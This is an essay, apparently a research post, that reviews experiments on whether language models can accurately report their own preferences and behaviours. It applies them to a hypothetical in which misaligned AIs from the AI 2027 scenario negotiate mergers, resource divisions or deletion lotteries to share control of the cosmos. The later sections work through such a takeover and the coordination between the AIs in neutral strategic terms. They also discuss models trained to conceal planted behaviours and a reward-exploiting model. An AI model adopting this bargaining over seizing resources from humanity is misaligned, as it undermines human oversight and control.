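Here each x is the amount of one attribute, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable, and each w is the character's weight for that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 50 for natural light, and two flats differ only in these attributes. If the first flat has 0.9 for height and 0.6 for light, they contribute −72 + 30 = −42 to its score. If the second has 0.2 and 0.3, they contribute −16 + 15 = −1. Macbeth therefore prefers the second flat, which has a lower ceiling and less light, a preference we would not have predicted from common sense.

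Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices for each character, 5,000 in all, without showing them the weights. They then inferred the weights the models were using from their choices between new pairs of options. These closely matched the planted weights, with a correlation of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices. The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions of the models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain how the trained models knew something about their new preferences that nobody had told them.

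The reports were still quite rough. A correlation of 0.54 means that they accounted for only about 29 percent (0.54 squared) of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose for 100 new characters, using only their own ideas of what each would like, the accuracy of their reports rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people is about 0.80.

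This last result is encouraging for Agent-4. It has no list of correct answers about its own drives, so it can't train itself to report them directly. But it could train known preferences into copies of itself, train the copies to report those, and then ask them about the drives they already had. The experiment is only a modest precedent, because the preferences GPT-4o already had concerned questions such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and GPT-4o may have had nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

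### Reports that come later than choices

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models so they could look inside them. They again used 100 characters and five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa was choosing a washing machine, with planted preference weights for noise, price and three other attributes. They left each model's original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes what the model does.

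They saved copies of the adapter during training, called checkpoints, and tested how well the model chose and how well it reported at each one. The figures for a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, were:

| Checkpoint | Match between choices and planted weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By checkpoint 1000 the model was already choosing well, but its reports of its preferences were poor. Over the rest of the training its choices improved a little and its reports improved a great deal, although it was never trained to give reports.

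Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the large one, with correlations of around 0.9, but never learned to report accurately. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between reports and choices was negative, so attributes the model favoured tended to get low weights in its reports. Atkinson and colleagues don't have a firm explanation for this.

Most of the models had reported their preferences somewhat more accurately before they learned the planted ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the models had been using common sense both to choose and to report, which would make the two agree. Training then replaced their sensible choices with arbitrary ones, and their reports didn't change to match. Similarly, an AI that starts out as a conventional assistant and picks up stranger drives later might go on reporting the assistant's preferences as its own.

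Google's Gemma 4 models didn't show this delay. Their reports either improved along with their choices during training or stayed poor throughout. Only the larger of the two, with 31 billion parameters, ever reported accurately, and only in some training runs. Qwen3-32B avoided most of the early collapse when it could reason before answering, though Atkinson and colleagues tested this on a single run. Agent-4 would certainly think before describing its values, so its reports might not lag as badly as Qwen3's did at checkpoint 1000. But the Gemma runs with poor reports suggest that more training doesn't always make reports accurate.

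### Where a network stores its preferences

Qwen3-32B processes text in 64 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. To locate the planted preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers and checked when the model's choices and reports changed. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately than in the one that didn't.

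They suggest that the model already has a mechanism for putting what it knows into words, but that this mechanism can only use information stored early enough in the network. Similarly, a guide standing halfway along a factory's production line can describe the parts already fitted to a product, but not the ones added further down the line.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, had learned to choose well but not to report its preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, so that it had to store the preferences early, its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers left the correlation near zero or negative. A network's ability to describe a preference may depend on which layers training stored it in. An AI with many drives could describe some easily but hardly describe others that are just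 as strong.

### Checking whether a report is grounded

The same researchers looked for a sign that a model's report comes from the process that produces its choices. For each new character, they trained a pair of small adapters, one on each of the two Qwen3-32B checkpoints. In the 32 pairs they kept, both adapters chose well, but only the one on the later checkpoint reported faithfully.

For every part of an adapter, they then estimated how much it contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. This gave two long lists of numbers, a and b, which they compared using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

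similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an adapter's three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to its choices. If they also contribute 3, 1 and 0 to its reports, the similarity is 1. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 3 to its reports, the similarity is 1/10, because the parts that matter most for one task do nothing for the other.

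The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful group, layer 38 was the most important for both reports and choices. In the unfaithful group, layer 38 was the most important for reports but layer 49 was for choices, so these models seem to have used different parts of the network to choose and to describe themselves.

Atkinson and colleagues also checked this by switching off all of an adapter except the parts that mattered most for one task, then testing it on the other task. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

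The test could be very useful to an AI deciding whether to trust its own reports, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the report or know the right answer. But so far it only distinguishes groups. The two groups' scores overlap, and a low score is weak evidence that a particular report is wrong. A model with a low score might still report accurately by some other route, just as a man can know that he snores because his wife told him.

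### Whether a stored fact is enough

That possibility is the main objection to all of these experiments. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They say an introspective report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from its input alone. They also require the model to represent its own internal states, as some computer programs can describe the values they hold in memory as well as use them.

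Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input. But they point out, as Plunkett and colleagues had, that the reports may come from stored knowledge. While GPT-4o was learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth, it might separately have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ones. It could then report that fact without using whatever produces its choices.

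Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an experimenter's change to a model produces both a new behaviour and an accurate report of it, but the behaviour does not contribute to the report. Betley and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their own results.

A merger may need only a stored fact. In the earlier example of a successful merger, the successor gave project 1 half of the resources because A had reported a weight of 0.6. It would have done the same if A had looked up the number in a file. Singh and colleagues' second condition seems to matter even less here, because a successor can use an accurate report whether or not its parent has representations about its own states.

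Grounding matters when nobody can check a model's report against its choices. Plunkett and colleagues could check GPT-4o's reports by watching it pick flats, but nobody can watch Agent-4 arrange a thousand solar systems before the merger. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-knowledge may fail in new situations, since training can't supply a fact about every one, whereas a report that draws on the actual decision process could in principle remain accurate. Stored facts can also go out of date. If Agent-4's drives shifted during a century of reflection, a grounded report would change with them, but an ungrounded one might still describe the old drives.

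AIs could train themselves to base their reports on the internal states they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained hundreds of models to report simple internal signals, such as the activity of one neuron. Ordinary training on correct answers led the models to rely on other signals that correlated with the right one. When the researchers altered the signal directly and trained the models to report the altered value, the reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. This method depends on changing the signal precisely, which researchers can do for a neuron but not yet for a drive spread across much of a network.

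### Describing AIs in general

A stored fact that a model recites about itself may not even describe that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests. One set measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject, but it often did.

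The correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did was only 0.04 across all the tests. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35. The models seemed to know how AI assistants usually behave but very little about how they themselves differed from other assistants.

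The models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Three leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the success of Plunkett and colleagues, because models had to report different things in the two experiments. Plunkett and colleagues had GPT-4o report weights that it used every time it compared two flats. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something across many situations. They suggest that a network may never represent such a rate at any one moment, because the rate exists only as a pattern in what the network does over time. If so, the model has no stored rate to report. The same could be true of many of Agent-4's drives,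 especially those that operate only in some situations.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their reports partly described their earlier behaviour. Agent-4 could have the same problem if it trained itself to report its drives. It could avoid this by training a copy instead of itself, but the copy would then be describing a different system, and someone would have to check that its reports were correct.

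### Noticing a change from the inside

Other experiments test whether a model can notice a change researchers have just made to it. They don't involve preferences, and the model has no chance to store a fact about the change beforehand.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected concepts into Anthropic's Claude models. He found the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust" by subtraction, much as researchers find persona vectors. He told the model he might inject a thought, sometimes added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

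At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It did this before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models tested, did best, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve, but Lindsey stresses that it is highly unreliable and that models still usually fail.

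Singh and colleagues suspected that models might only be noticing that something was odd. They added a condition in which they injected nothing and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection. Even when the models had the option of answering that the text had influenced them, they couldn't reliably tell an injection from the influence of the text. Singh and colleagues had no access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested, so their result weakens his interpretation without refuting it.

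Models can also contain information that they fail to report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Yet a simple formula applied to the same activity distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. A model trained on this task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so the failure seems to be in putting the information into words.

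In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tracked this gap through a model's training. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity while it read one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a formula applied to the model's internal activity identified the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the formula reached 99.1 percent and the model 89.6 percent.

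As in the study by Atkinson and colleagues, the information was there long before the model could report it. But Rubin and colleagues caution against reading much into the model's eventual success. The formula could do better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights, so a strong disturbance may be unusually easy to locate, and a conflict between two drives may be harder.

These gaps are less worrying for Agent-4 than they would be for a person. If it can't put a preference into words, it may still be able to read the preference from its own network, as Ferrara read the alterations with a formula. But it would first have to know what to look for. Ferrara and Rubin could build their formulas because they had made the alterations themselves and knew the right answer in every case.

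A model's rating of its own internal state can respond to that state and still be misleading. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied the ratings models give when asked to score an emotional state. Changing the state inside the network changed the rating as expected, but the rating often followed a different state more closely than the one asked about, and asking the question disturbed the state. An AI asked to rate its drive for knowledge might similarly give a number that partly measures its desire for approval.

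### Training models to list their drives

In most of these experiments, the question names what the model has to report. Agent-4 would also have to discover which drives it has. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to this task in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a planted behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or mentioning tidal pools in any context. Then they trained a single adapter that could be added to any version to make it describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question.

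The adapter also worked on models with quite different kinds of behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on the 56 AuditBench models, which had been trained not to admit what they did. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the planted behaviour in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions with an adapter rose from 37.7 percent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent in one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10 percent at every size.

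Shenoy and colleagues think that the adapter draws out knowledge the models already have. Adding just one vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in one model, which would be surprising if the model had to learn about itself from scratch. This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, since a poor self-report may only mean that the model hasn't been trained to give a good one.

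Their hardest case, which is closer to Agent-4, was a rebuilt version of the reward-exploiting model that human teams had investigated in 2025. The model had 52 related behaviours. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never mentioned the goal behind them all, getting a high score. An AI that described itself only this well could give its negotiating partner a list of habits without mentioning what they were for.

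The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that the model already had when the adapter was trained. When Shenoy and colleagues planted two AuditBench behaviours after training an adapter, the models described them correctly in 22 and 26 percent of answers. The rates fell to 8 and 10 percent when the behaviours were already in the model on which they trained the adapter. Agent-4's drives are of this second kind, since no version of Agent-4 exists without them. Models with the adapter also often reported behaviours they did not have, usually ones from the adapter's training examples. In a merger, a falsely reported drive could do as much harm as an unreported one, because the successor would use resources on something that neither parent wanted.

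### From five weights to a mess of drives

The most accurate reports in these experiments concern five numbers, the weights a model gives to five attributes. The question lists the attributes to rate, and each weight stays the same in every choice. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has thousands of conflicting heuristics and imperatives, and even 1,000 drives would form 499,500 pairs that might interact, compared with 10 pairs for five attributes.

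Fixed weights also can't express a preference that depends on the situation. Suppose Macbeth gives high ceilings a weight of 80 in bright flats and −80 in dim ones. If half the flats are bright, the single weight that best fits his choices is about zero. A model that reported zero would match the fitted weight, but a successor that relied on that report would ignore ceilings, even though Macbeth cares about them in every flat.

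A more capable AI may report on itself much better than any of these models. Accurate reports of the planted weights appeared only in the larger open models, and training improved reports in several experiments. But at checkpoint 1000, the weights Qwen3-32B reported had little to do with its choices, even though it could already choose well for a hundred different characters. So even if Agent-4 pursues its drives with superhuman skill, that isn't evidence that it could write them down for Consensus-1.

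## How well the AIs must know their values for a merger to pay

Two AIs can gain from a merger without perfect self-knowledge, as long as each knows its values well enough for the successor to serve it better than a fight or any other available deal would. The poor self-reports of today's models are a serious concern if a slightly wrong report loses nearly everything, but much less of one if it only makes the future slightly worse.

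### What a wrong report costs

In the earlier illustration, A and B divided resources among three projects with diminishing returns, and A's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, B's weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and A's bargaining weight of 0.8 led to shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Now suppose that A has misread itself. It honestly reports weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the successor calculates the shares from those:

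Project 1: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

Project 2: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30

Project 3: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

A's true weights determine how much this hurts. Its loss is the difference between its utility with the right shares and its utility with the wrong ones:

0.6 ln(0.50/0.34) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.30) + 0.1 ln(0.20/0.36) = 0.2314 + 0 − 0.0588 ≈ 0.173

Because A's weights add up to 1, multiplying every project's resources by f changes A's utility by ln f. A loss of 0.173 therefore leaves A as badly off as if it had kept the right division but lost about 16 percent of all resources, since e^−0.173 is about 0.84.

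B did nothing dishonest, but it does very well out of the mistake:

0.1 ln(0.34/0.50) + 0.6 ln(0.36/0.20) = −0.0386 + 0.3527 ≈ 0.314

Since e^0.314 is 1.37, B gains as much as if all resources had grown by about 37 percent.

The flawed merger is still better for A than a fight that would have ended in the same 50–30–20 division but destroyed more than 16 percent of the resources. A's mistake would also have caused most of its loss without any merger. If A had owned everything and spent it 40, 30 and 30 percent, it would have lost about 12 percent compared with spending according to its true weights.

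A's report values project 1 at 1.33 times project 3, when the true figure is 6. That error, a factor of 4.5, is much larger than the typical shift that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks. If A had been only half as far off and reported 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would have lost about 7 percent.

### Leaving something out

A fares much worse if it forgets a project altogether. Suppose there is a fourth project that only A cares about. It deserves a tenth of A's weight, and A's other three weights shrink in proportion to make room for it. With a correct report, the fourth project would get 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of the resources. A doesn't mention it, and by luck it ends up with a millionth of them anyway. A's loss on that project is:

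0.1 ln(0.08/0.000001) ≈ 1.13

The other projects get slightly more than they should, which offsets about 0.08 of A's loss. The net loss is about 1.05, and e^−1.05 is 0.35, so A is as badly off as if it had lost 65 percent of everything. If the project got nothing, the logarithm would make the loss infinite. Real values may have a floor, but A can clearly lose far more by leaving a drive unreported than by reporting it with the wrong weight.

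Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a robot pursues a goal that mentions only some of them. If the robot's efforts reach a final state, every feature the goal leaves out ends up at its minimum, because the robot can always take a little more from it to improve a feature the goal includes. They also identified the conditions under which lowering that minimum can make the person's loss arbitrarily large.

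Their main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to pursue only the first two. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls steeply. The same happens with any other pair of the four, so choosing better measures doesn't help for long.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the person can still benefit by updating the robot's goal at regular intervals. This supports letting the parents correct their successor, which the charter of a deferred merger could allow. One parent's values can also happen to make up for what the other forgot. If B had cared about the fourth project too, the successor would have given it a real share even though A forgot it.

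### The price of waiting

An AI that knows it is unsure of its values can delay the merger and study itself. Suppose A thinks its weights are equally likely to be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If it merges today, its honest report is the average, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). These are the weights it reported by mistake before, so the shares are again 34, 30 and 36 percent.

If A learns the truth before the successor spends anything, the successor can use the right weights. The table compares the results, in units of log utility, with those of merging today.

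| A's true weights | Shares if A learns them first | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | +0.173 | −0.314 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 18%, 30%, 52% | +0.057 | +0.157 |
| Average | | +0.115 | −0.079 |

The first row is the earlier calculation in reverse. In the second row, A's gain is 0.2 ln(0.18/0.34) + 0.5 ln(0.52/0.36), and B's is 0.1 ln(0.18/0.34) + 0.6 ln(0.52/0.36). A would give up about 11 percent of all resources to learn its weights in time, because e^−0.115 is 0.89. B loses the equivalent of about 8 percent on average, because e^−0.079 is 0.92.

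B loses by waiting, even though its favourite project gets 36 percent on average either way. With diminishing returns, a certain 36 percent is worth more than an even chance of 20 or 52 percent. B would therefore rather merge today, and A has to compensate B for waiting.

A could offer to raise B's bargaining weight from a fifth to a third if B agrees to the delay. The shares would then be 43, 30 and 27 percent in the first case and 17, 30 and 53 percent in the second. B would do very slightly better than if it merged today, and A would still gain 0.085, the equivalent of about 8 percent of all resources.

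The delay itself would lose very little. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and cosmic expansion puts about three of them permanently out of reach each year, according to *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025), an essay on what a very good future would require. A thousand years of reflection would lose some 3,000 galaxies, or 0.000015 percent of those within reach.

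The greater danger is that peace breaks down in the meantime. If a war destroyed half of all resources, A would lose ln 2, or 0.693. A's gain of 0.085 from waiting would then disappear if the chance of war were 0.085/0.693, or about 12 percent. Two heavily armed AIs might well face a risk of that size. They could lower it with a truce, but a truce has its own drawbacks. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the parties at first shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, because physical inspectors can easily check that, and they need nearly a year to make enough chips for a permanent arrangement.

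### Value fragility

These calculations assume that a future based on slightly wrong values is still fairly good. Carlsmith has examined the opposite idea, which he calls value fragility. It holds that if two agents' settled values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will usually be worth little to the other. A's mistaken report describes an agent slightly different from A, so if values are fragile, a successor that faithfully follows the report could build a world that A finds almost worthless.

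The intensity matters because similar values often lead to the same ordinary actions. Two gardeners may differ slightly about what makes a garden colourful but still buy much the same plants. If they could rearrange every atom in the garden, one might want a kind of flower that has never existed and the other painted gravel. Consensus-1 would have that kind of power over whole planets, so its parents could agree with all its decisions for years before discovering that it had been aiming at something else.

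Whether values are fragile is a separate question from whether reflection has one endpoint. Agent-4's copies might all settle on the same values, but a successor with a slightly inaccurate version of them could still waste nearly everything. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have shown that values are fragile, and he would like a more rigorous account of when they are.

*Complexity of value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, compares getting values right to dialing a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person 90 percent similar to their friend. The entry also describes a future that respects every human value except novelty, in which people might relive one perfect experience forever.

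Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.021. They also describe views on which bad things count separately from good ones, and good things can't outweigh bad ones beyond a certain point. On one natural version, a future falls short of being mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. An AI with such values would need to report its aversions even more carefully than its desires.

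### Which picture is right

The product model and the three-project example have the same form, though they look like opposites. A's utility, 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.1 ln x₃, is the logarithm of a product, x₁^0.6 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.1. A lost only 16 percent from its wrong weights because they left all three factors well above zero. When it forgot the fourth project, one factor fell almost to zero, which eliminated most of the value. Multiplication therefore doesn't make values fragile as long as the report includes everything that matters.

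How quickly returns diminish matters more. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot that can stand on a square to its left or its right. Only one square earns a reward, and the robot thinks it is slightly more likely to be the left one. If every turn on the rewarded square is worth the same, the robot should stay on the left square forever. But if returns diminish even mildly, it should keep going back and forth. Armstrong concludes that small errors have small effects when the best available compromises give every goal something. But when the options lie on a straight line between two extremes, a small error can move the outcome from one extreme to the other.

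The same is true of the three projects. If each project's value grows in proportion to its share, the successor puts everything into the project with the highest joint weight. When A reports correctly, that is project 1, and A's utility is 0.6. When A reports mistakenly, it is project 3, with a joint weight of 0.36, and A's utility is 0.1. The mistake now lowers A's utility by 83 percent, compared with 16 percent before.

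A smaller mistake might have done no harm. If A moves 0.18 of its weight from project 1 to project 3, project 1 still wins by 0.356 to 0.344. If it moves 0.19, project 3 wins by 0.352 to 0.348. With proportional returns, A needs to know its weights only well enough to tell which project wins.

The most demanding case is an AI that wants as many copies as possible of one exact pattern. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value grows in proportion to resources, there is probably a single best way to arrange a given amount of matter, and nearly all other ways are worth far less. An AI that described its favourite pattern slightly wrongly would then get a universe full of slightly wrong copies. Adjusting the weights would not help, because the error is in the description of the pattern.

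A drive that is easily satisfied matters less and less as resources grow, so Agent-4's mess of drives may be less forgiving than its variety suggests. Suppose an AI's utility is ln x + y, where x is what it spends on laboratories and y is what it spends on expanding its collective. Another unit spent on laboratories adds about 1/x to utility and another unit spent on expansion always adds 1, so the AI spends one unit on laboratories and everything else on expansion. Laboratories then get a tenth of a budget of 10 units, but only a millionth of a budget of a million. *Convergence and Compromise*, another Forethought essay, makes a similar argument about people and predicts that most of the cosmos will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

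An AI with messy drives might be able to tolerate mistakes about its values when dividing Earth's resources, but not when dividing those of many galaxies. Much depends on whether any of its drives is insatiable. If none is, a small part of the universe could satisfy nearly all of them, and the AI might get that much even from a merger based on a poor understanding of its values. If one is, the AI should spend most of its self-study on that drive. In AI 2027, Agent-4's wish for knowledge and influence has no obvious limit, but nothing in the story shows how quickly further gains become less valuable to it.

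### Dividing the resources

If values are fragile, a merger also has less to offer. Its main advantage over simply dividing resources is that the same resources can sometimes satisfy both AIs' values. *Convergence and Compromise* calls things that do this hybrid goods. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose a shared design gives each of two AIs 90 percent of the value its own design would. If value is proportional to the resources used, using the shared design everywhere gives both AIs 90 percent of the most they could get, while an 80–20 division gives them 80 and 20 percent.

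According to the essay, such gains are unlikely when both sides' values grow in proportion to resources and each needs something very particular. Superficially similar values can even be harder to combine than different ones. No hybrid activity would satisfy two people who care about worship but follow different gods, whereas either might reach a good compromise with an environmentalist.

In the three-project example, dividing the resources loses nothing compared with merging if A and B each spend according to their own weights. With 80 percent of the resources going to A and 20 percent to B, the totals are 50, 30 and 20 percent, the same as in the merger. But if each also takes the other's spending into account, both will be tempted to leave project 2 to the other. A then spends nothing on project 3, B spends its whole share on it, and project 2 gets about 27 percent instead of 30.

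A's ignorance also does less harm here because, as under a treaty, A can decide later how to use its share, and it doesn't have to give B anything in return for permission. If A used its share at once according to the mistaken weights, the result would be as bad as the flawed merger.

An AI still has to know its own attitude to risk. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of winning everything in a fight and would otherwise get nothing. If the value it places on resources grows in proportion to their amount, it should refuse any share below 80 percent. If that value grows with the square root of the amount, it should accept as little as 64 percent, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8. An AI that misjudged its attitude could settle for 16 percentage points too little, or start a war when it should have accepted the offer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two misaligned AIs would probably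 lose an all-out war, but they get three-quarters of space between them because they are willing to gamble and the aligned AI would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything.

### Drawing lots

Gatlen Culp, who doubts that the AIs could extract their values reasonably quickly, suggests that they might deliberately gamble instead. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40 percent chance of taking control and its Chinese rival a 10 percent chance, with a 50 percent chance of destroying both. The two could instead sign a contract that deletes one of them at random, with an 80 percent chance of deleting the rival and a 20 percent chance of deleting Agent-5. This would double each AI's chance of taking control and keep their relative chances the same.

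The contract requires little self-knowledge. The winner keeps its whole network, including drives it has never noticed, and can go on reflecting for as long as it likes. But each side needs a rough idea of how bad the other's victory would be. Let mutual destruction be worth 0 to the weaker AI, its own victory 1 and Agent-5's victory r. The contract adds 10 percentage points to the weaker AI's chance of winning and 40 to Agent-5's, so the weaker AI gains 0.1 + 0.4r. If r is below −0.25, it would rather fight.

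Under the lottery, the two AIs give up everything they could gain by compromising. The size of that loss again depends on diminishing returns. The table below uses the same three projects to show how well each AI does under four arrangements. Each figure is the share of all resources that would leave the AI equally well off if it could spend that share entirely as it liked. In the division and the lottery, A learns its true weights before it spends anything.

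| Arrangement | A, diminishing returns | B, diminishing returns | A, proportional returns | B, proportional returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger with correct weights | 96% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| Merger with A's mistaken weights | 81% | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| Division, 80–20 | 96% | 61% | 83% | 33% |
| Lottery, 80–20 | 84% | 49% | 83% | 33% |

With diminishing returns, both AIs do much worse in the lottery than in a division. A does slightly better in the lottery than in the flawed merger, but only because it finds out what it wants before using its winnings. If it won and then made the same mistake, it would do worse than in the flawed merger, at about 75 percent. With proportional returns, the division and the lottery are equally good, and B would prefer either to a merger based on correct weights.

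Some AIs should prefer the lottery to a division. Dai's staple AI, which sees no value in a universe that is less than 60 percent staples, would get nothing from a 20 percent share but would accept a 20 percent chance of getting the whole universe. An AI whose drives are easily satisfied should choose the division, since a fifth of the universe may give it nearly everything it wants.

Culp also points out that the lottery is hard to enforce. Each AI has to be sure that the loser has been deleted, without giving the other AI a way to delete it early. No stronger third party exists to run the draw. Honest reports about values don't solve this problem, because an AI can describe its values accurately and still refuse to be deleted after losing. A division needs enforcement too, but a loser that still owns a fifth of the universe has much less reason to break the agreement.
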